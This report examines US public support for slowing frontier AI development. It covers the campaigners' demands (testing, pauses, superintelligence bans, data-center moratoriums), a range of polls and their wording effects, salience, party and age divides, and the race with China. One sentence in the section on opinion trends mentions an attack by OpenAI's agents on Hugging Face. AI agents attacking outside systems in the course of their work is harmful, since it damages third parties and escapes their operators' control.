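# Public support for slowing AI development: why agreement in polls has been hard to turn into a movement

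## What slowing AI would mean, and what counts as public support

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete to build ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier models. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and a growing number of politicians have asked these companies to go slower, or governments to make them do so. The requests differ considerably, but all are for a slowdown, meaning any deliberate reduction in the pace of developing the most capable AI systems.

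Calls to slow AI come from two kinds of worry. One is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The other is present harms, which people can already observe or expect soon, such as lost jobs, harm to children or higher electricity bills. Slowing AI might also delay useful tools and medical advances, and a country that slowed alone might fall behind its rivals. Campaigners who stress existential risk are therefore asking people to delay benefits they can see because of a danger that most people cannot check for themselves.

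### What campaigners ask for

The mildest demand is for stricter testing before release. Developers could train any model they liked but would have to satisfy an outside examiner before releasing it to the public. Leading proposals in Congress include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, goes further. Companies would have to submit their plans to a new federal department before development and get its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). How much such rules would slow AI depends on how long the examiners take and how often they refuse approval.

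Some people in the AI industry want a way to deliberately control the pace of development. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which does not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but left open when they should be used.

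A pause, or moratorium, halts a named activity for a set time or until a condition is met. The best-known call for one is the open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* discusses both that letter and a late-2026 proposal for a pause of perhaps ten years, during which manufacturers would make only chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones.

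Other campaigners want a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the 2023 letter, organised a statement in October 2025 whose text appears in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Its signatories want development prohibited until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said this was not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set no conditions for lifting their ban. Their summary lists prison terms of up to 20 years, and their definition of superintelligence also covers systems that only "match" human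 performance across a broad range of tasks.

The remaining demand is for a halt to data centers, which are buildings full of computers that train or run AI systems and use large amounts of electricity. In March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, proposed an immediate federal halt to AI data centers until national safeguards were in place. The conditions in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) range from the future of humanity to utility prices, so a person could support the bill without thinking about superintelligence. Daly, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Some of the people who fear superintelligence most think the bill has the wrong target. Krueger (2026), an AI researcher who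 founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI's risks, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that a halt to construction is not enough and that governments should stop the production of chips that can train new models.

"Support for slowing AI" can refer to any of the five demands, or to several at once. The polling firm Data for Progress found that 68% of likely voters backed the Sanders–Casar proposal, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so respondents who supported only one could not say so. Organisations that worry about superintelligence also disagree on the remedy. Roll Call quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praising the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferring "a more measured approach".

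### Four things called public support

The word "support" is also ambiguous. In its weakest sense, it means an opinion someone states when an interviewer asks. Stating it commits them to nothing, and they may not have thought about the subject before or think about it again.

Salience is how important people find an issue compared with other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that salience does much to determine whether politicians respond. It draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A question about AI alone can hide this low ranking. In September 2026, about 8 in 10 US adults told the Associated Press-NORC Center, a polling organisation, that it was extremely or very important for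 the government to keep AI under human control, but they were not asked to weigh this against other concerns, such as food prices.

Intensity is how much a person's view on an issue affects what they do, such as how they vote, whether they join a group, or whether they give money. It can differ from salience, since someone may rank AI second among national problems and still choose a candidate based entirely on the first. Political scientists use the term "issue public" for voters who hold settled views on one topic and care deeply about it. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) devised a new way to identify issue publics and concluded that they exist but are smaller than earlier scholars had presumed.

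Public support becomes visible through organised action, such as joining groups, protesting, donating and volunteering for candidates. This shows officials who cares and puts some pressure on them. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in mid-November 2026 to demand a treaty between the United States and China, according to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*. The organisers had announced other rallies in about 20 cities, so this one count is thin evidence about the whole movement. Partner lists are no better as a measure. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names a nurses' union and well-known environmental groups as partners in a walkout that October, but the list does not show how many of their members walked out.

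What a politician does can depend on how strongly voters hold their opinions, as well as on how many hold them. Suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 640 want a slowdown, 270 do not, and 90 have no view. Suppose also that 1% of those who want a slowdown would choose a candidate on that issue alone, compared with 5% of those who do not. Everyone else votes on other matters. A candidate who supports a slowdown then gains 640 × 0.01 = 6.4 votes and loses 270 × 0.05 = 13.5. This is a net loss of about 7 votes per thousand, enough to lose a close race, even though most voters want a slowdown.

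The shares of 1% and 5% are invented, and the result depends on them. The majority position gains more votes than it loses if the share of the majority who vote on the issue is more than 270/640, or about 42%, of the share of the minority who do. If 5% of the minority vote on it, the threshold for the majority is about 2.1%. The majority therefore does not have to care as much as its opponents. In this example, about seven more majority supporters in every thousand voters would have to vote on the issue to close the gap.

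The reasoning follows a general theory of elections from *Frustrated Majorities*, in which Hill argues that candidates sometimes side with an intense minority because they can be more certain of winning its votes. In the chapter *Majoritarian Politics and Minority Interests*, Hill (2022) says it is incomplete to blame special interests or the failures of voters, as people usually do, when a majority does not get its way. The arithmetic does not depend on his larger claim, that a politician who frustrates a majority may be representing constituents properly. That claim has been less well received, and Goidel, Davis and Gaddie, in their review of the book, guessed that most readers would not accept all of it.

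### The puzzle and five explanations

Most Americans now say AI is moving too fast. Yet the groups organised to slow it have stayed small, and federal policy has not followed public opinion.

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* puts the share at 64%, from the same September poll. Congress stalled on AI legislation that month, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, and in early December the Associated Press still found no consensus on the core of a bill. The nearest thing to a national rule was a voluntary accord between President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies. However, Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials examined it. More than 100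 communities had also enacted moratoriums on data centers by March. Policy may also be changing. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

In a Politico poll in six countries, between 45% and 51% of respondents in each country preferred a pause to reduce risks, while 30% to 40% preferred to continue for "significant benefits", as Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported. This gives some reason to doubt that people value AI's benefits more than they fear its dangers, and that "too fast" is an easy answer they abandon once they see what they would have to give up. If that were so, support should fall sharply when a poll question names what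 would be given up, and it should fall most among people who already use AI and like it. The poll's pause option, however, described present AI as good enough, so respondents had to forgo only gains they had not yet seen.

Another explanation is that the danger is an uncheckable risk, one that ordinary people cannot confirm or rule out from experience and must take on someone's word. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by the Los Angeles Times, could picture self-driving trucks running up and down his local interstate day and night, but for machines that turn on people he drew on the film *Terminator*. If this is the obstacle, warnings about present harms should move people more than warnings about extinction, belief in the risk of extinction should depend heavily on trust in whoever gives the warning, and opinion should shift after an incident that anyone can see.

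Voters may support slowing AI but rank the issue low. A voter can fully believe the warnings and still care more about rent. If this explanation is right, large majorities should support slowing AI in polls, but few people should name AI among the country's most important problems or change their votes over it. Policy should also begin to move once the issue ranks higher, which makes the period after November 2026 a useful test.

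If organised interests block action, policy should lag behind opinion even when voters care a great deal. Evidence for this would include money and lobbying concentrated on the bills and candidates that threaten the industry, and restrictions that succeed when citizens vote on them directly but fail in legislatures. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the founding of several super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The White House's position is harder to attribute to lobbying, because Trump describes AI as a race with China that the United States must win, and a president may believe that without being lobbied.

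The last explanation is that the campaigns may have chosen poor demands, messages or messengers. If so, the same public should respond differently to a different request, speaker or framing (the aspect of a subject that is emphasized). Trippenbach and colleagues take this view and recommend talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. Krueger, by contrast, complains that a demand limited to data centers asks for less than voters want. Rothman (2026), writing from outside the movement in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, mocks campaigners for taking the 1980s campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals as their model, and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was an idea of "unmatched strategic vacuity". Even if this criticism of the strategy is right, the danger from AI could still be real.

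Several of these explanations could be true together, and some reinforce others. People may rank an issue low because they cannot check it. A low ranking also gives organised interests more influence, because elites and institutions do most to determine policy when the public is not paying attention, as Trippenbach and colleagues note. The most useful evidence would therefore support one explanation over another. If the issue became more salient but federal policy did not change, that would count against low priority as the main cause and in favour of organised opposition.

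A sceptic would say that the movement has failed to grow because the case that AI is dangerous is weak and the public has sensibly discounted it. If so, concern should fall as people learn more. Trippenbach and colleagues, who think the danger is real, concede that in the research they reviewed both experts and the general public considered catastrophe unlikely. But the public may no longer discount the danger. In every country in the Politico poll, more than half of respondents saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. Some well-informed people are also among the most worried. Common Dreams quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though people who already fear this are more likely to take such a job. A person may also think disaster unlikely and still reasonably refuse a 5% chance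 of it. Counting opinions cannot show whether the case is weak, because that depends on the AI systems themselves.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A poll records how people answer one wording of a question at one time. Repeating the same wording can show a trend, and asking people to rank issues can measure salience, but polls are poor predictors of what people will do. Experiments that give different messages to randomly assigned groups can establish that a message changed people's answers, but they seldom follow people long enough to learn whether the change lasted or led to a donation or a vote.

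Unlike surveys, the histories of earlier campaigns, such as those against smoking and nuclear power, cover decades and involve real opponents and real trade-offs. But there are few of them, and writers tend to pick the ones that suit their argument. AI also differs from smoking and nuclear power in ways that could matter. For example, nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, whereas smokers had relatives who had died of lung cancer.

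Elections are the best test of how strongly people support something, because votes have consequences. They are also the hardest to interpret, because voters have to choose a whole candidate, and even a vote on a ballot measure doesn't show the voter's reasons. In November 2026, the data center industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures. Krueger took this as a sign that voters want a pause on AI itself, but someone who only wanted a lower electricity bill would have voted the same way.

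## Opinion polls: how many people want AI development slowed

Pollsters most often ask whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Americans gave much the same answer throughout 2026. In the Associated Press-NORC poll of September, 64% said "too fast" and 8% "too slow" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a larger Pew Research Center survey in February, 63% said "too fast" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), as did 65% in a poll for The Economist at the end of May (YouGov, 2026). In January, 6 in 10 registered voters gave that answer in a Fox News poll (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*), though Fox asked about the use of AI, not its development.

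The agreement is more striking because the pollsters treated people without an opinion differently. In the Pew survey, 16% said they were not sure. In the AP-NORC poll, almost everybody chose one of the three answers, since the Los Angeles Times gives 27% for "about right" and the three shares add up to 99%. The share calling the pace about right was 19% to 22% in the polls where many people stayed undecided (Pew and YouGov) and 27% to 30% in those where few did (AP-NORC and Fox), but the share saying "too fast" was no higher in the second group. People with no view probably tend to choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer. Other differences between the polls could produce the same pattern, but if guesses made up much of the "too fast" majority, one would expect that majority to be larger where few people stayed undecided.

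In March, 51% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected. This figure doesn't show how many people want a slowdown, because someone delighted by the speed could give the same answer.

### Slowing, pausing and banning

People who think AI is moving too fast may still not want it slowed, for instance because they doubt that a government could do it well. In September, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked directly about slowing AI. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said slowing it would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and about a third were unsure or gave no answer. That majority is smaller than the one AP-NORC found for "too fast" a few days later. Some of the difference may come from people who dislike the pace but have no opinion on the remedy.

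Support can grow even when the proposal goes as far as a pause. In mid-2025 the survey firm Verasight asked about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) gives 67% in favour, 16% against and 17% not sure. The wording helped the proposal by attributing the idea to "some experts" without mentioning any who opposed it. It also attached a condition that sounds easy to meet, so a respondent could say yes while expecting the pause to end within months.

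That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 open letter, commissioned its own poll. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause until developers could show that advanced AI was safe, and nearly three-quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. Because these shares total well over 100%, more than a third of respondents must have endorsed both, although a halt and slow progress are different policies. Many of them were probably expressing a general wish for care. A campaign group also chooses which questions to pay for. The report covers the risks and benefits of advanced AI before people's overall position on it, and if the interviews followed the same order, respondents had just been thinking about dangers when they gave that position. Even so, support for a pause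 was close to the level Verasight found.

Support for a ban depends largely on what the ban would cover. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans wanted AI development slowed and "very few" wanted it stopped completely. Yet in 2023 the Sentience Institute, a think tank that runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, found 63% in favour of banning AI that is smarter than humans. The results are compatible, because a ban on smarter-than-human AI would let people keep the chatbots they already use, while stopping AI completely suggests taking those tools away. The ban in the Sanders–Casar proposal, which 68% supported, is also of the narrower kind. Support therefore seems to depend more on what respondents imagine they would lose than on how strict the demand is, and few of these questions specify what the loss would be.

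| Poll | When and whom | What the pollster asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right"? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, about a quarter about right |
| Pew, reported by Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? ("Not sure" offered) | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% right pace, 16% not sure |
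| The Economist and YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026; adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 65% too quickly, 1% too slowly, 22% right pace |
| Fox News | January 2026; registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 60% too quickly, 6% too slowly, 30% right pace |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026; adults | Is AI developing faster or slower than you expected? | 51% faster, 38% as expected, 8% slower |
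| Reuters/Ipsos, reported by The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? | Most say slow it, "very few" stop it |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025; 1,509 adults | Do you support a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans, until regulation is stronger? | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
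| Future of Life Institute, reported by Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | Should there be an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds in favour |

### Good or bad for society

Pollsters also ask whether AI does more good or more harm overall, and the results depend heavily on which answers they offer. When respondents had to take a side in October 2026, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Other pollsters also offered a middle answer, that AI would do about equal amounts of good and harm. Pew included it when asking about the next 20 years, as did the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) when asking about the next 10. Gallup and Bentley University also included a middle answer in their joint surveys,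 reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Poll | Negative | Positive | Equal | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, October 2026 | 57% | 42% | not offered | – |
| Pew, February 2026 | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 39% | 18% | 35% | 8% |
| Gallup, 2026 | 39% | 9% | 52% | – |

In polls that offer a middle answer, the negative share is 17 or 18 points lower than in the ABC poll, and the positive share is 24 to 33 points lower. The ABC poll came later, so opinion may have worsened in the meantime, but that could not explain its much higher positive share. More likely, many people who call AI good when pressed have mixed feelings, and such feelings are less common among those who call it bad. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% called it "extremely" good, which fits this explanation.

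Most people who want AI slowed do not share the campaigners' strongest fears. YouGov asked whether people agreed that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, a claim adapted from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. In the same sample, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 43% of the sample said so without agreeing with Yudkowsky's claim. The ABC poll asked a milder question, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, but 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 73% that it would hack secure computer systems. People who think AI is advancing too quickly therefore have different reasons for thinking so, and those worried about jobs may not want the same remedy as those afraid of extinction.

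### Party and age

Democrats and Republicans both tend to say AI is developing too fast, but the gap between them varies by poll. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view, a gap of 22 points. Four months earlier, YouGov had found a gap of 5 points, with 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents saying the same. The gap may have widened because some Republicans followed President Trump, who by September was publicly resisting calls for a slowdown. The difference might also come from the pollsters' methods, and only a repeat of the same poll could settle the question.

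The Republican majority in the AP-NORC poll is also uncertain. The margin of error for the whole sample is 2.9 points. If Republicans made up about two-fifths of it, the margin on their 54% would be nearer 5 points, and the true share could be just under half. In the ABC poll, 51% of Republicans called AI good for society and 47% called it bad, while 63% of Democrats called it bad. About half of Republican voters would agree with a Republican candidate who proposed a slowdown, and about three-quarters of Democratic voters would agree with a Democrat who did.

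Young adults have turned against AI faster than the population as a whole. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who said AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, ten points below the figure for all adults. By 2026 it was 47%, eight points above. Pew and ABC also found that people under 30 were more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on society. Young people use chatbots more than anyone else, which counts against the idea that familiarity with AI increases support for it.

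On the pace of development, though, the age pattern is inconsistent. AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over said "too fast", according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). Fox had found the reverse in January, with voters aged 65 and over more worried. In the YouGov poll, 28% of people under 45 called the pace about right, compared with 18% of older people. Young people may have changed their minds during 2026. Age brackets may also matter, because YouGov's under-45s include many millennials. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) reported a 2025 Axios Harris poll in which millennials were the generation least likely to want companies to get AI right even if that was slower, at 63%, compared with 74% of Gen Z and 91% of baby boomers.

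### Has opinion moved?

Comparing different polls across years reveals little about whether support for slowing AI has risen or fallen, because the questions differed in the action they proposed, the reasons they supplied and the answers they allowed. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 YouGov poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In 2026, 55% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing would be good, which would suggest a fall of 17 points. But Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated in 2023 that 51% of Americans supported a pause and 25% opposed one, while Verasight's figures in 2025 were 67% and 16%, which would suggest a rise of 16 points.

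Polls that repeat the same question give better evidence of how opinion has changed. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. By this measure, the public was no more hostile after three years of campaigning and rapid technical progress. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share telling the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Attitudes were already hardening, then, before the summer of 2026. But none of these questions is about the pace of development, and someone could become more worried about AI in schools without wanting frontier research to slow.

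That summer brought a run of AI incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The headline figures were nearly the same before and after, at 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll, but opinion on the pace of AI may still have changed. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, and nobody knows how those people would have answered AP-NORC's question. Small differences in wording can also affect results as much as real events do. In early May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, while a question YouGov calls "similar" got 65% three weeks later. Opinion is unlikely to have fallen six points in that time, so the difference probably came from wording or chance. Either could easily hide a change of the same size when comparing two different pollsters.

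Several of the surveys that do repeat their wording came too early. Semafor reported Gallup's rise on 29 July, so the rise cannot reflect anything that happened in August or September. Annenberg interviewed largely the same people in February–March and again between 16 June and 19 July, when the Hugging Face attack was only just becoming public. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The panel could detect changes in opinion, since opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points over the same months.

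In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share saying that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. If both surveys had about 1,277 respondents, chance could produce a difference of nearly 4 points. The August survey came after the July attack, so the rise, if real, would reflect September's news, such as the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed. The evidence is consistent with a small increase in concern but does not establish one.

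Even a perfectly repeated pace question would miss some of the effect. Someone who already said "too fast" in the spring and was then badly frightened by the incidents would give the same answer in the autumn. The incidents may have changed how much people cared rather than which side they were on, and a question with three answers cannot measure that change.

### Are the majorities shallow?

Sceptics have good reason not to read too much into these figures. When YouGov (2026) let people choose any number of words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned". Both words are mild, and people can choose them without supporting any particular policy. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing AI would be good or bad, about a third of respondents had no answer, even though the subject was getting heavy news coverage.

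Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever is proposed, could inflate some of the results. The risk arises when people can only support or oppose one proposal, as in Verasight's question about a pause. YouGov's respondents did agree with statements from opposite camps. Besides worrying about the pace, 65% accepted a claim by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up ways of doing things we cannot yet imagine. But these beliefs are compatible, and half the sample rejected Yudkowsky's claim. Agreement bias also cannot explain the answers about pace, because respondents could choose "too slow" or "about right" as easily as "too fast".

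A more serious possibility is that people make up their opinions when the interviewer asks. If most answers were improvised, the same people should answer quite differently a few months later. Annenberg interviewed people twice, and the correlation between their earlier and later answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. For how often they used AI, a fact about their own behaviour, it was 0.66. People's views of AI were thus about as stable as their reports of using it, though real changes in use would have lowered the second figure. The impact calculation covers 1,089 of the 1,241 people interviewed twice. The rest probably answered "not sure" at least once, so it leaves out the people most likely to be improvising. It also concerns AI's impact rather than a slowdown, and someone can hold a consistently negative view of AI without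 ever having considered whether to pause it.

The use of online panels is a weaker reason to doubt the results. YouGov draws its respondents from an "opt-in" panel of people who volunteer for surveys (YouGov 2026, late July poll), and who may spend more time online than the average American. AP-NORC and ABC used randomly selected panels, and both AP-NORC and Pew Research Center (2026) conduct some interviews by telephone. The share answering "too fast" differs by no more than a couple of points between the opt-in and random panels, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the majority.

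The best reply to the sceptics is that the majority appears with different pollsters, samples and wordings, and among supporters of both parties, while "too slow" never gets above 8%. In Verasight's poll, 36% strongly favoured the pause and only about 5% strongly opposed it. Politicians sometimes side with a minority that feels more strongly than the majority. If strong feeling in a poll turned into votes, they would have no such reason to oppose a pause, because people who felt strongly favoured it by about seven to one. Either strong answers in a poll have little bearing on what people do afterwards, or something other than the balance of opinion is holding politicians back.

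Consistent results across polls can rule out a bad sample or an odd phrase as the explanation, but not a flaw the polls share, and nearly all of these questions leave out the downsides of a slowdown. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when Fox asked voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 still chose the careful approach. But a "careful approach" can mean anything from an extra month of testing to a ban, and respondents could not know how much of the lead over China they would be giving up.

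## Surveys that weigh benefits against slowing

If people resist a slowdown because they value AI's benefits, support for caution should fall when a survey question mentions the benefits they would give up. Support should also be lowest among the people and countries that expect the most from AI. Existing surveys allow a rough check of both predictions, but most of their questions are about safety rules, and someone can want strict rules without wanting AI to develop more slowly.

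### Naming the price

Large majorities still favor caution in most AI survey questions that tell respondents what they would have to give up. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology and so had no obvious interest in this result. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, "even if that delays breakthroughs", while 23% wanted speed even if that led to mistakes.

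The 8 in 10 voters who preferred careful development in Fox's December 2025 poll had an easier choice. That option did not mention losing the lead over China, so voters who chose it may have expected to keep the lead as well (Fox News, 2025).

In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) stated that drawback explicitly, asking voters whether the bigger risk was limited regulation of AI companies or strict regulation that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Limited regulation worried 43% more, strict regulation worried 33% more, and 23% were unsure. Among respondents who picked a side, 57% were more worried about too little regulation in this poll, while 81% wanted care in the Fox poll. Linking strict regulation directly to China taking the lead probably explains some of the difference. But Napolitan also asked what people feared rather than what they wanted done, and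 the phrase "strict government regulations" may put off voters who distrust government.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, by the polling firm Change Research, that raised the same warning. Most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. Swartz does not give the size of the majority, so it could be far below Fox's 80%.

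Almost no polls name a domestic benefit that people would give up by slowing AI. The "breakthroughs" in the Axios Harris question come closest, but they could mean a cancer drug or a better chatbot. In May 2026 Fox asked voters whether regulation should give priority to protecting the public or to promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% chose protection and 19% chose innovation. "Innovation" is as vague as "breakthroughs". A better test would ask whether people would accept a slowdown that delayed a treatment for a common disease by five years, or one that left wages lower by a stated amount. Pollsters have asked few such questions, if any. The six-country Politico poll may hint at the results, because its alternative to a pause promised "significant benefits", and the pause led by much less than caution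 did in most of the American polls.

| Poll | What the question set against caution | Caution | Speed or lighter rules | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Faster development of AI | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Axios Harris, 2025, reported by Axios | Earlier breakthroughs | 77% | 23% | – |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A global lead over China | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | The risk that China takes the lead | 43% | 33% | 23% |
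| Change Research, April 2026, reported by Swartz | Possible loss of the lead to China | Majority | – | – |
| Fox News, May 2026, reported by Balara | Innovation | 80% | 19% | – |

Support for the strictest measures drops when people can choose something milder. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, asked likely voters to choose between policies in several pairs. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that a temporary ban on more powerful systems beat having no rules by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Support for banning a local data center was 57% when the alternative was a data center without AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative was one with safeguards. Many people who would accept a ban therefore seem to regard it as second best, which fits the idea that they want to keep AI's benefits. However, the wording made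 the standards attractive by presenting them as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control. A voter who doubted that they could do this would have had more reason to choose the ban.

### The race with China

A common argument against slowing AI is that China would not slow down. If only American companies held back, Chinese companies would build the same systems a little later. The United States would lose economic and military advantages, and the danger, if there is one, would still come. According to Swartz, President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have claimed that regulation could make America lose its lead.

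Many advocates of a slowdown accept that a country acting alone would achieve little, so they ask for an international agreement. They also argue that no country would win a race to build a system it couldn't control. Whether the United States could slow down and still be first depends on how far ahead it is. It could spend an extra year on safety if it had a two-year lead, but not if its lead were three months.

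In June 2026, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 34% said it was somewhat important and 22% said it mattered little or not at all, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). In the same survey, 36% thought China was ahead, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. This is a difficulty for anyone who warns about losing the lead, because people who believe China is already ahead might want the United States to catch up but don't think it has a lead to protect.

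Who supports slowing AI also depends on which drawback the question mentions. In the Pew survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over, but only 26% of those under 30, thought leading the world in AI was extremely or very important. Balara reported that older voters were more inclined than those under 30 to favour speed when Fox's December question mentioned China. When Fox's May question mentioned innovation, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of those under 30. Older people seem to value AI more for what it does for the country's position than for the new products it might bring.

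An agreement with other countries would address the concern that China would get ahead if the United States slowed down, but American voters are divided on it. In Fox's May poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, while 6 in 10 Republicans preferred acting independently. Republicans who want AI slowed may therefore reject the kind of agreement most likely to make a slowdown work.

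### Why people in China are more optimistic

Some of the best evidence for the benefit explanation comes from comparisons between countries. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* cites a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. People in China encounter AI in useful forms, according to the article. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen cities, medical chatbots help patients avoid hospital queues, and most leading models are free.

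It also gives reasons that have little to do with the technology's usefulness. The government promotes AI heavily and plans for it to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027. Some parents said they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit harmful ones. China has also grown rich very quickly, and people who have seen technology transform their families may expect the next invention to do the same.

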